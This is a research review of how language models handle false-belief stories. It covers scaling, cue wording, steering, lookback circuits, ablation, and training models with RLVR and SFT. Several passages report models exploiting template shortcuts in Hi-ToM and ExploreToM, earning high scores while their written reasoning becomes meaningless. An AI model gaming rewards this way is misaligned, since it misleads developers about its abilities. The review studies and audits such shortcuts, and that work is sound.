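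The table applies this to the scores Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for the last pretraining checkpoint of each OLMo 2 model. All figures are percentages except the differences, which are in percentage points.

| Parameters | Cue | First location, false belief | First location, true belief | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Explicit | 29 | 25 | 4 | 52 |
| 1 billion | Implicit | 25 | 23 | 2 | 51 |
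| 7 billion | Explicit | 56 | 31 | 25 | 63 |
| 7 billion | Implicit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 52 |
| 13 billion | Explicit | 94 | 81 | 13 | 56 |
| 13 billion | Implicit | 54 | 10 | 44 | 72 |
| 32 billion | Explicit | 98 | 65 | 33 | 67 |
| 32 billion | Implicit | 83 | 25 | 58 | 79 |

The 13-billion-parameter model used the character's knowledge far more when the sentence named only an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). The 7-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern. A test that used only one cue could therefore rank the two models in either order, depending on the cue. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that names the first location almost every time has little room to show a difference.

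Kouwenhoven's team concludes that scale helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones. The table seems to support a slightly more favourable description. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the models became more inclined to name the first location, which lowers their scores on true-belief stories, but the difference between the two kinds of story also grew, from 15 points to 46 when averaged over the cues. For the attentive human readers, it would be about 65. The 32-billion model also beat the 13-billion one here (73% to 64% over both cues), whereas the smaller model did better in the comparison of 41 models. That study tested the released models and scored the words slightly differently, so small changes in method can evidently reverse the ranking of two neighbouring sizes.

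The researchers argue for crediting a model with theory of mind only if its score doesn't depend on whether the character's belief is true. That standard may be too strict, because adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder, though their gap is much smaller than the models'.

### A character who cannot be wrong

In every passage, one character moves the object and so knows where it is. Rivière and colleagues rewrote the last sentence of each of the 192 passages to ask about that character. In Sean's story, the sentence becomes "Anna thinks the book is in the", and the right answer is the basket whether or not Sean watched her put it there.

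With the explicit cue, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrongly favored the box. The only other model to make this mistake was the 14-million-parameter Pythia. The OLMo 2 model also leaned more towards the box when Sean had been out of the room, although the question wasn't about him. In the regression, the explicit cue multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 9 (a shift of 3.19 in base-2 log-odds), and Sean's ignorance multiplied them by about 2.5 (a shift of 1.35). Ullman had found a similar error in GPT-3.5, which expected the person who moved a cat to look for it in the old place.

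To check whether the model had failed to follow the story, the team added questions about plain facts to the passages. Two asked where the object was at the start and at the end of the story. The 13-billion-parameter model generally answered these better than the belief questions and improved on them earlier in training. A model that always favored one location couldn't do well on both, so this is good evidence that it learned to follow the object before it learned much about what people believed.

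The other two questions asked who had put the object in its first place and who had moved it. The model did well on the second but couldn't answer the first, and it favored the mover's name throughout pretraining. Rewording the questions so that they differed only in the location gave the same result. A model that always names the mover would get the second question right, so its success there is little evidence that it tracked who did what, though Rivière's team finds that success striking given the model's errors about the mover's beliefs.

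In many of the stories, readers can infer that Sean expects the book to be in the box because he put it there. The model could often predict where he would look but failed to identify who had put the book there, so it probably wasn't inferring his belief from his action. Rivière and colleagues suggest that it may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a unified ability.

### What "thinks" suggests

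Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked whether other models respond to the cue the same way. They gave the passages to 17 open models from six families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, many in several versions. They then used a regression to estimate how the odds of a right answer depend on the model's size, its training, the character's knowledge and the cue, allowing for differences between families.

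In the regression, switching from an explicit to an implicit cue changed the log-odds of a right answer by −1.11 in false-belief stories. The team presents this as a general effect, but in true-belief stories a second coefficient of +2.07 is added, which makes the net change +0.96. The implicit cue therefore cuts the odds of a right answer to about a third in false-belief stories ($e^{-1.11} \approx 0.33$) and multiplies them by about 2.6 in true-belief stories ($e^{0.96} \approx 2.6$). The explicit cue favours the first location in both kinds of story, so neither cue is harder in itself.

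Linguists have an explanation for why the word "thinks" might do this. Saying "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" commits the speaker to Bo's having gone. A speaker who is sure that Bo went would normally choose "knows", so a listener who hears "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" may infer that the speaker doubts it or believes the opposite. Trott and colleagues call this weak hint that the belief is false an anti-presupposition, and a model could learn it from ordinary text.

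People show the same bias. Among the attentive readers, the odds of naming the first location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after a sentence about an action. The effect varied widely between models, and a few showed the opposite effect, but the median model came close to the human figure. Trott's team concludes that the statistics of language could in principle explain this human bias, but not people's greater sensitivity to what a character knows.

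It's unclear from the data whether "thinks" is responsible, because the two sentences differ in more than the verb. "Sean goes to get the book from the basket" suggests that the book is in the basket, since he can only get it from where it is. The implicit sentence may therefore pull answers towards the real location, which could explain some of the gap between the cues. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two verbs and propose adding others, such as "believe" and "assume". Testing "knows" would also be useful, because if the linguistic account is right, ending a true-belief story with "Sean knows the book is in the" should remove most of the bias.

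A model could also have picked up the habit from the many false-belief stories on the internet, in which a character who "thinks" something is nearly always wrong. Searching the training data for exact copies of the passages can't rule this out. Kouwenhoven's team says finding out would require pretraining a model on text without such stories.

### Effects of each stage of post-training

In 2023, researchers suggested that instruction tuning might improve theory of mind because it rewards cooperation, as human conversation does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea in the same 17-model regression.

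Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better than base models, with about 1.4 times the odds of a right answer. They gained more on false-belief stories with an implicit cue, which base models handled poorly. Models further trained for reasoning did better still on false-belief stories with an explicit cue, with about twice the odds of base models, but they did worse on those with an implicit cue and on true-belief stories. Reasoning training seems to have strengthened the response to the word "thinks". Similarly, when o3-mini reasoned for longer, it gained on false beliefs and lost as much on true ones. However, the study included few reasoning models, and its estimates for them are very uncertain. The scoring also used the probability of the next word, so these models couldn't write out any reasoning first.

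OLMo 2 allows a closer look, because its developers released a copy after each stage. The results differ by size:

- The 13-billion model improved markedly on false-belief stories with an implicit cue, as Rivière and colleagues found too. Its scores with the explicit cue hardly moved, so post-training left its worst result, the explicit true-belief stories, about where it was.
- The 32-billion model gained least on false beliefs and lost a good deal on true ones.
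- The 1-billion model gained a little on false beliefs but did much worse on true-belief stories with an implicit cue.

Kouwenhoven's team credits supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation with most of the gains on false beliefs. By the formula above, only the 13-billion-parameter model clearly became more sensitive to what the character knew, because it improved on false beliefs without a matching decline on true ones. The largest model mostly shifted its answers towards the first location. The team suspects that this model had learned the general pattern of a false-belief story so well that it ignored details that didn't fit.

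The same recipe therefore helped one model and harmed another from the same family. A team that expected the 13-billion-parameter model's result to hold for the 32-billion one would have been wrong. The cooperation hypothesis doesn't explain the difference, because all the models went through the same kinds of training.

### Steering the answers

So far the evidence links "thinks" to the answers only by changing the text. Kouwenhoven's team also changed the network's internal activity, using the instruction-tuned 7-billion OLMo 2 model. For each pair of passages that differ only in the cue, they recorded the vector of activations at the last token, $h$, and took the difference:

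$$v = h_{\text{explicit}} - h_{\text{implicit}}$$

They call the result a "think" vector. They then ran the model on a passage and replaced $h$ with $h + \lambda v$ at one of the middle layers. Setting $\lambda = 1$ should make the model respond as if the sentence contained "thinks", and $\lambda = -1$ as if it didn't. To prevent the vector from carrying information about the story itself, they built it each time from the other eleven scenarios. Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12, with these results:

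| Story | Cue | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Implicit | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| False belief | Explicit | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| True belief | Implicit | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| True belief | Explicit | Little change | Accuracy rises |

In nearly all of these results, adding the vector pushes answers towards the first location, and subtracting it pushes them towards the real one. The exception is the explicit false-belief stories, where adding the vector should have helped or done nothing but instead made answers worse. The researchers suggest that the extra push was redundant and disrupted the model.

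The experiment shows that the difference between the two cues has a causal effect on the answers. It is less clear that the vector represents "thinks", as its name implies, because it captures every difference between the two sentences, including any hint that the book is in the place where Sean is going to get it. The team steered only one model and didn't check whether steering changes its answers to factual questions about the story.

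This kind of steering has limited use for a developer who wants better belief tracking. Subtracting the vector improves the model's answers on true-belief stories but worsens them on false-belief stories, without making the model more sensitive to what the character saw.

### How a network looks up a belief

If the word "thinks" biases the answer, something else must supply the information about who saw what. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how three finished, instruction-tuned models get this information: Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (405 billion) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion). The details below are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

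The team wrote simple stories with interchangeable parts. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt then includes a question about what one of them believes a container holds. It also includes the rules that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and that the model should answer "unknown" if they have none.

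At every token, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers to which each layer adds. Information can move from an earlier token $s$ to a later token $t$ through attention, whose strength depends on how well two vectors match:

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here the query $q_t$ is computed from the vector at the later token, the key $k_s$ is computed from the vector at the earlier one, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. In what Prakash's team calls a lookback, the network puts a label, called the address, at an earlier token beside useful information, called the payload. It also puts a copy of the label, called the pointer, at a later token. Because the pointer matches the address, attention links the two tokens and brings the payload to the later one.

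Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gets to "coffee" in five steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the names and containers carry labels for their order in the story. Bob is the first character and Carla the second; the bottle is the first container and the cup the second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" carries copies of Carla's and the cup's labels, which serve as the address. Its payload is the label "second drink".
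3. The question mentions Carla and the cup. By layer 34, copies of their labels have reached the last token, where they act as a pointer. They match the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the label "second drink".
4. Up to layer 52, the last token carries that label but not yet the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the label acts as a pointer in its turn. It leads back to the second drink in the story, and attention retrieves the word "coffee".

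The network fetches a label first and the word later. Labelling everything and looking up the answer later is sensible because, as Prakash and colleagues point out, the network has to process the story before it reaches the question that determines which facts matter.

To test the fourth step, the team ran the model on a second story with other drinks and the sentences in the opposite order, so that Carla's cup came first and contained tea. They copied the vector at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. If the vector held the answer, the model should output "tea". If it held only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which isn't the right answer to either story. When they copied the vector at layers 34 to 52, the model consistently output "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, the model output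 "tea" in all 80 test cases. A vague association between words seems unlikely to produce that switch.

Another lookback deals with who can see whom. When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer to what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". In layers 10 to 23, the model stores a label for this relation at the tokens of the new sentence. Replacing the vectors at that sentence in those layers changed the answer, and so did replacing the vectors at the question after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, replacing either alone had no effect, but replacing both did, as one would expect if the pointer and the address have to match. The researchers couldn't determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves, because the stories have only two characters.

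The first five steps are not specific to theory of mind. They connect a person, an object and a state, which a model needs to do for all sorts of text, and they would work equally well for the question of what Carla put in the cup. The lookback for visibility comes closer to theory of mind, since it changes what the model attributes to Bob without changing what is in the cup. But an uninformed character in these stories has no belief at all, whereas Sean has a false one, and the prompt states the rules that a reader of Sean's story has to supply. The team reports that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, an existing set of theory-of-mind stories.

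The results also explain only successes. Prakash's team chose these models because they scored above 80% in both settings, which most of the models it tried did not, and analysed only stories that the models got right. The team didn't study the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so the results don't show whether that model confused who put the book in the box because it failed to attach the right person to the object and place.

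### A small set of sensitive parameters

Another approach is to damage a network and see what it can no longer do. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated how much each parameter affects the loss on false-belief stories and selected the most sensitive ones. From this selection they removed parameters that also matter for predicting ordinary web text, then set the rest to the average value in their part of the network. They did this to models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and to Jamba, which has a different architecture.

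Changing selected parameters, at most 0.005% of each matrix and sometimes less than 0.001%, lowered the average score on Kosinski's stories and their true-belief controls from 61.7% to 49.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

The damaged models were also worse at copying out a text, and most did worse on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so the parameters don't seem to be specific to theory of mind. Wu's team traces the damage to rotary position embedding, the method most of these models use to encode word order. Changing the parameters disturbs that encoding, so attention goes to the wrong words. A model that can't keep track of where words are will have trouble with Sean's story and with many other texts. In Jamba, which doesn't use this method, the average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

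Some individual scores also rose. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers rose from 18.5% to 54.5%, but its accuracy on the version in which the character knows the contents fell from 77% to 40%. Testing only the false-belief stories would have made the damage look like an improvement. The model's overall average hardly changed.

Two choices also make the effect look larger or more specific than it may be. For each model, the researchers report the number of parameters that lowered the test scores most. They also describe the effect on general language ability as marginal, which fits some models better than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.03 nats, while the score on the stories fell by almost 10 points. For Llama 3 8B, the loss rose by about 0.2 nats, which is a lot by the standards of a scaling law.

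In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release, Wu's co-author Zhang says that models use built-in patterns for tracking word positions to "form internal 'beliefs'". The experiments support a more modest claim, that answering questions about beliefs depends on tracking positions. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) also presents evidence against a separate module for theory of mind, finding that theory of mind is functionally integrated inside language models with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends.

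### Explanation or forecast

Researchers found all of these mechanisms by analyzing models that had already been trained. Developers who know that a 70-billion-parameter model uses lookbacks can't infer from this whether the next model will have them, or how much text it will need to develop them.

The findings could help with forecasting if a mechanism reliably formed before the scores improved. An experiment that Prakash and colleagues cite is slight evidence that this can happen. A transformer learning to keep track of variables in simple programs went through three phases, from shallow rules of thumb to a systematic method. Prakash's team examined only finished models, but someone could search OLMo 2's checkpoints for lookbacks and see whether they form before, with or after improvements in answers about beliefs.

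The order in which abilities appear offers a more basic warning. If a model can't yet report where the book is at the end of the story, it probably won't soon track what Sean believes about it. But learning to report locations doesn't guarantee that a model will track beliefs. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to report locations but later misjudged the beliefs of a character who had just moved the object herself.

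Extrapolating from a model's own learning curve would also have been risky. Rivière and colleagues found that late in the first stage, this model's accuracy suddenly dropped on explicit true-belief passages while rising on implicit false-belief ones. A single shift towards naming the first location would produce both changes. Across the checkpoints they sampled, the model averaged 50% on the explicit true-belief passages and 30% on the implicit false-belief ones. By the last checkpoint, it scored 19% and 54% respectively in Kouwenhoven's results. An engineer who extrapolated from most of its training would have overestimated the first score and underestimated the second.

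Nobody knows whether a second training run with the same setup would show that shift at the same point, or at all. Both checkpoint studies followed one training run per model size, and in the experiments that trained small networks from many random seeds, networks with the same setup sometimes learned different rules.

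## Training models to reason about beliefs

A developer can try to improve how a finished model handles beliefs by training it further on stories with questions about who believes what. Since late 2024, several teams have done this with open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of 2026. They nearly always raised the score on the kind of question they trained on, often by 30 points or more. It is much less clear whether the models improved at anything else, and two teams that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model reached opposite conclusions on that question.

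### Rewarding a checked answer

Most of these teams used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model is given a story and a question, such as where Sean thinks his book is, and writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then checks the tags and the answer. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) gave a reward of 0.1 for correct tags and 1 for a correct answer, while *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 for each.

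The model makes several attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares their rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhong's team used, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose three of eight attempts give the right answer and all eight have the tags in place. The three right attempts get an advantage of 1.29 each and the other five get −0.77. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that story. The questions therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does. Sarangi and Salam used a similar algorithm,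 REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the average for a whole batch of questions.

The program never checks the reasoning itself. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters this way, on 3,200 questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, rose from 41% to 79%, while its responses became 88% shorter and its reasoning was often just the answer written twice. The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing long responses, and the version with a long context window tracked who had seen what fairly coherently.

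Lu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers without any reasoning, which worked about as well as RLVR and often better. Even the model with half a billion parameters improved from 24% to 88% on fourth-order questions (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks), although the training data only went up to third-order questions. Lu's team suspected that models can do well on the benchmarks without doing much reasoning about minds.

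### Generating the stories

Training takes thousands of stories with reliable answers. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built ExploreToM to generate them. It assembles a plot from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After each action, it updates a record of what every character knows and what they think the others know. The answer key comes from this record rather than from a language model. A language model then turns the bare plot into prose. In samples of 100 questions, a human reader agreed with the key on 99% for bare plots and 89% for the prose versions. Some of the prose examples therefore probably teach the wrong answer.

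Random plots make poor training material. When Sclar's team generated stories with two to four characters and two to four moves, at least 78% of them raised no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. A model can answer every question about such a story by following the object. The generator therefore searches for difficult plots, extending partial ones a few actions at a time and giving priority to those with a low value of

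$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of questions about the partial plot $s$ that a chosen language model answers correctly, and $h(s)$ is lower when the finished plot is more likely to meet the user's specifications, such as the number of characters.

The team used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 of these examples, then tested it on five other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a classic set of stories about moved objects, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM. The gains were smaller on BigToM (75% to 81%) and OpenToM (F1 of 0.39 to 0.46), and the score on FANToM, which uses conversations, stayed close to zero. ToMi and Hi-ToM are the benchmarks most like the training data, because programs also generate their stories, in which characters enter, leave and move things. Sclar and colleagues attribute the low FANToM score to length, since its conversations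 can exceed 1,000 tokens and their training examples had at most 300.

The researchers also varied the share of training stories in which characters' beliefs differ, from none to all, while keeping the number of examples at 85,000. The model needed a high share of these stories to do well on ToMi. This is direct evidence of control over performance, because the researchers changed only the content of the data. It also suggests why ordinary text may be an inefficient way to teach this skill, if most of it, like most random plots, gives readers no reason to track each person's beliefs separately.

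### Seven mixtures and one held-out test

Sarangi and Salam asked whether a model that masters one benchmark gets better at others. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets (Hi-ToM, FANToM and prose stories from ExploreToM), using 900 examples from each dataset. They used a fourth dataset, OpenToM, only for testing. It consists of longer stories, written by a language model, in which one character moves an object and another may not notice.

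The table shows accuracy in per cent, with bold for datasets that the model had trained on.

| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but prompted to reason | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | **82.9** | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | **91.5** | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | **85.1** | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5 | **93.0** | **71.7** | 61.8 |
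| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | **83.2** | 24.0 | **81.2** | 61.2 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | **79.0** | **91.0** | 42.5 | 56.9 |
| All three | **81.1** | **92.0** | **81.2** | 59.4 |

Every model did far better on the datasets it had trained on but only about as well as before on OpenToM, where scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%. The OpenToM test had 600 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The experiment rules out a large gain but not one of 2 or 3 points. Stopping training earlier wouldn't have helped, since accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks stayed flat from the first epoch to the last.

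The untrained model scored only 27% on FANToM, although the task is a choice between two answers and guessing should give about 50%. The model must have either systematically preferred the wrong answer or had trouble with the format. Correcting such a fault is worthwhile, but it could account for a good part of the gain of about 65 points.

Sarangi and Salam also tested the FANToM model on the same kind of conversation, but asked it to list all the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, rather than choose between two answers. It scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. A model that had learned to work out who heard what should have been able to use that skill on both kinds of question.

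The results on Hi-ToM are stranger. The team trained further models on questions of particular orders and got these scores, again in per cent:

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

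After training on first-, second- and third-order questions, the model did best on fourth-order ones, which it had never seen and which people find very hard. Another model, trained only on fourth-order questions, got barely a third of the first-order ones right, though anyone who can work out what four people think about one another's beliefs should be able to work out what one person thinks. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models had learned to exploit patterns in Hi-ToM's templates.

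### A rule that solves Hi-ToM

Zhong and colleagues saw the same oddity. After training on Hi-ToM, their model scored 89.5% on first- and second-order questions and over 95% on third- and fourth-order ones, though its reasoning made no sense. They looked through the data by hand and found that the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left. Following this rule gives the correct answer to 95% of Hi-ToM questions, and to 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

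To see why this is a shortcut, suppose Nathan, Emma and Jack are in a room with some beans in a crate. Nathan leaves, and then Jack moves the beans. If the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks the beans are, the right answer is the crate, because Nathan doesn't know they were moved. The rule also gives this answer. Now suppose Emma leaves first, Nathan sees Jack move the beans to an envelope, and then Nathan leaves. Nathan should still think Emma believes the beans are in the crate, but the rule gives the envelope. If the rule scores 99% on a dataset, very few of the higher-order questions in it can be like the second case, so a model can do well while ignoring everyone in the question except Nathan.

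The same rule doesn't explain all of Sarangi and Salam's results. If it scores 99% on the higher orders and 95% overall, it must score around 90% on the lower ones. A model that had learned the rule from fourth-order questions would therefore also do well on first-order questions, but their model's score on those fell to 35%. It probably learned some other regularity in the fourth-order stories.

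### Auditing the datasets

After this discovery, Zhong's team looked for shortcuts in eight datasets that researchers use to test or train theory of mind. They gave a language model a sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose rules that might predict the answers. They turned each rule $h$ into a small program, ran it on other questions and measured its accuracy $A(h)$. A rule counted as a shortcut if

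$$A(h) - \max\left(\tfrac{1}{K},\, A_{\text{majority}}\right) \ge 0.2$$

and the difference was statistically significant. Here $K$ is the number of answer options and $A_{\text{majority}}$ the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. With evenly balanced yes/no questions, for example, a rule had to be right at least 70% of the time. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option or its overlap with the story, predict which option is right.

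Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM failed. These include all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets and both sources of Lu's training data. OpenToM and the conversation dataset ToMATO passed, as did MMToM and MuMA-ToM, which combine text with video. Passing means only that this search found no rule that met the threshold. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some shortcuts, and a network can combine several weak clues that each fall below the threshold.

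Shortcuts in ExploreToM are a serious problem for training, because a model can earn most of the reward without attending to the characters. In 58% of the questions, the model is asked for a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. On the other 42%, naming the last container is right 72% of the time. Together, these two rules answer 87% of all questions correctly.

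Two rules reach 75% overall on ToMi, which mixes factual questions with questions about beliefs. One rule is to name the last container whenever the question contains "really" or "now", and the other is to name the first container when it contains "beginning". Naming the last container is the correct way to answer a factual question like "Where is the apple really?" The 75% therefore makes a total score on ToMi hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that a trick can solve the belief questions.

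ExploreToM's 27-point gain on ToMi looks less impressive because both the training data and the test failed the audit. The fine-tuned Llama model still scored 95%, well above the 75% that the two rules achieve, so it must have got many of the belief questions right as well. It may have done so by tracking beliefs or by using some rule that the audit missed. Separate scores for factual questions, false beliefs and true beliefs would be more informative than the total.

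### What shortcuts do to training

Zhong's team then trained two Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. They used SFT on answers alone, RLVR with written reasoning, and RLVR without it. All figures are percentages.

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM, 3B model | ExploreToM, 7B model | Hi-ToM, 3B model | Hi-ToM, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 62.0 | 38.5 | 43.6 |
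| SFT | 96.4 | 95.8 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
| RLVR with reasoning | 93.2 | 94.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| RLVR without reasoning | 95.8 | 96.1 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The score on Hi-ToM fell by 6 to 10 points. A language model acting as judge also rated the logical consistency of the written reasoning at 1.0 out of 10 after training, down from 4.5. A team that looked only at ExploreToM scores would miss both declines and conclude that it had nearly solved the problem, that SFT beats RLVR with reasoning, and that a 3-billion-parameter model is as good as one more than twice its size.

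Hi-ToM is an odd choice for measuring the damage because it has a shortcut of its own. The answer is usually an earlier container, so a model that had learned to name the last one could score lower without losing any ability. Results also differ on the direction of the effect. Sarangi and Salam's ExploreToM model lost 7 points on Hi-ToM, which agrees with Zhong's result, while Sclar's gained 29. Sclar's team used a different base model, and their 79,700 examples included bare plots, which resemble Hi-ToM's templates more than the prose versions do. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

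### Results on cleaner data

RLVR with reasoning performed best on the datasets that passed the audit. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's OpenToM scores in per cent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The first- and second-order columns exclude questions about a character's attitude.

| Training on OpenToM | All questions | First order | Second order | New settings | Reversed stories |
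|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 83.1 | 95.0 | 77.3 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| RLVR without reasoning | 78.7 | 92.7 | 79.0 | – | – |
| RLVR with reasoning | 89.1 | 95.0 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 81.2 |

RLVR with reasoning beat SFT by 6 points overall. It had no advantage on first-order questions but a large one on second-order questions and on attitudes (76% to 65%). Its lead was 2 points on ToMATO and averaged 7 points across the two video datasets.

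This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning works better than supervised fine-tuning, because the RLVR model could write out its reasoning first while the SFT model had to answer at once. When Zhong and colleagues took that reasoning away, RLVR did worse than SFT. They didn't test SFT on examples that include good reasoning, because such examples are expensive and would have given SFT more help than RLVR got. Training on them might well have narrowed the gap. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, report that a 4-billion-parameter model learned to negotiate better from examples that included reasoning about the other party's mind than from examples of actions alone.

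For the "new settings", GPT-5 rewrote the household stories to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport, without changing the plot. The RLVR model lost only 1 point, while the SFT model lost 7, which suggests that the SFT model's answers depended more on the wording or household details of the original stories.

The reversed stories are a harder test. GPT-5 changed as little as possible, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer became a different one. A model that had learned to react to the general look of a story would keep giving its old answer. From the accuracy before the change, $a$, and after it, $b$, the researchers calculated a lower bound on how often a model that was right the first time was also right the second time:

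$$\frac{a + b - 1}{a}$$

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every error on the changed stories falls on a story the model had previously got right. Even then, the RLVR model correctly changed its answer for about 79% of the stories it had first got right ($(0.891 + 0.812 - 1)/0.891 = 0.79$), compared with 59% for the SFT model. Some of the RLVR model's remaining errors came from edits that left the right answer unclear. This result is better evidence than the headline score that the model used the facts that matter, though the edited stories still share OpenToM's plots and style.

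Zhong's team also trained models only on first-order questions and tested them on second-order ones. On OpenToM, the RLVR model reached 74%, compared with 65% for SFT and 46% without training. This was well below the 88% that RLVR reached when training included second-order questions. Unlike Sarangi and Salam's models on Hi-ToM, the model scored lower on the harder questions.

### Two verdicts on the same model

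Sarangi and Salam claim in their paper's title that small models do not learn a generalisable theory of mind from reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can reliably bring out theory of mind if the data have no shortcuts. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the obvious explanation is that Zhong and colleagues had better data.

This explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The teams used different algorithms and numbers of training examples, and Zhong's learning rate was forty times as high. Their tests also differed, even when the benchmark had the same name. On first-order questions about an object's exact location in OpenToM, the untrained model scored 79% in one study and 48% in the other, perhaps because Sarangi and Salam used longer stories and a different prompt. Because of these differences,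 and because only the second team trained on OpenToM, a score of 61.8% in the first study can't be compared directly with 89.1% in the second.

The fairest comparison uses a dataset unrelated to the model and its training data. After training on OpenToM, Zhong's RLVR model improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a clean test, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. ExploreToM failed the audit, so the gain on it can't be interpreted. The 2.9-point gain on ToMATO is close to the 2.6 points that the best of Sarangi and Salam's seven models gained on OpenToM, which they reported as a failure. The two papers' results on transfer to an unfamiliar clean benchmark are therefore similar, though their conclusions differ much more.

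Clean data alone also don't explain the improvement, because the SFT model trained on the same OpenToM questions dropped from 67.5% to 56.8% on ToMATO.

A direct test would take few resources by the standards of this field. A team could train one copy of a model on ExploreToM and another on OpenToM, with the same algorithm and number of examples, and test both on ToMATO. If only the OpenToM version improved, data quality would be the likely cause. Zhong and colleagues came close by using one recipe for both datasets, but they tested the ExploreToM models on Hi-ToM and the OpenToM models on ToMATO and ExploreToM.

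### Larger models and richer rewards

*ZenGen* (2026) trains the largest models in this line of work, Qwen models with 8, 14, 27 and 32 billion parameters. Its recipe tries to address several of the weaknesses above. It starts with SFT on examples that include reasoning, keeping only reasoning that leads to the right answer. The RLVR stage that follows uses only questions that the model answers correctly some of the time. On open-ended questions, another language model scores the reasoning itself, for example on whether it separates what a character believes from what is true. A second round of training covers emotions, negotiation and social norms.

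The team also screens its training data for shortcuts by deleting the story, the question or the answer options and checking whether a model can still answer. This would not catch the Hi-ToM rule, which needs both the story and the question, so the screen is weaker than Zhong's audit for the shortcut that caused the problem.

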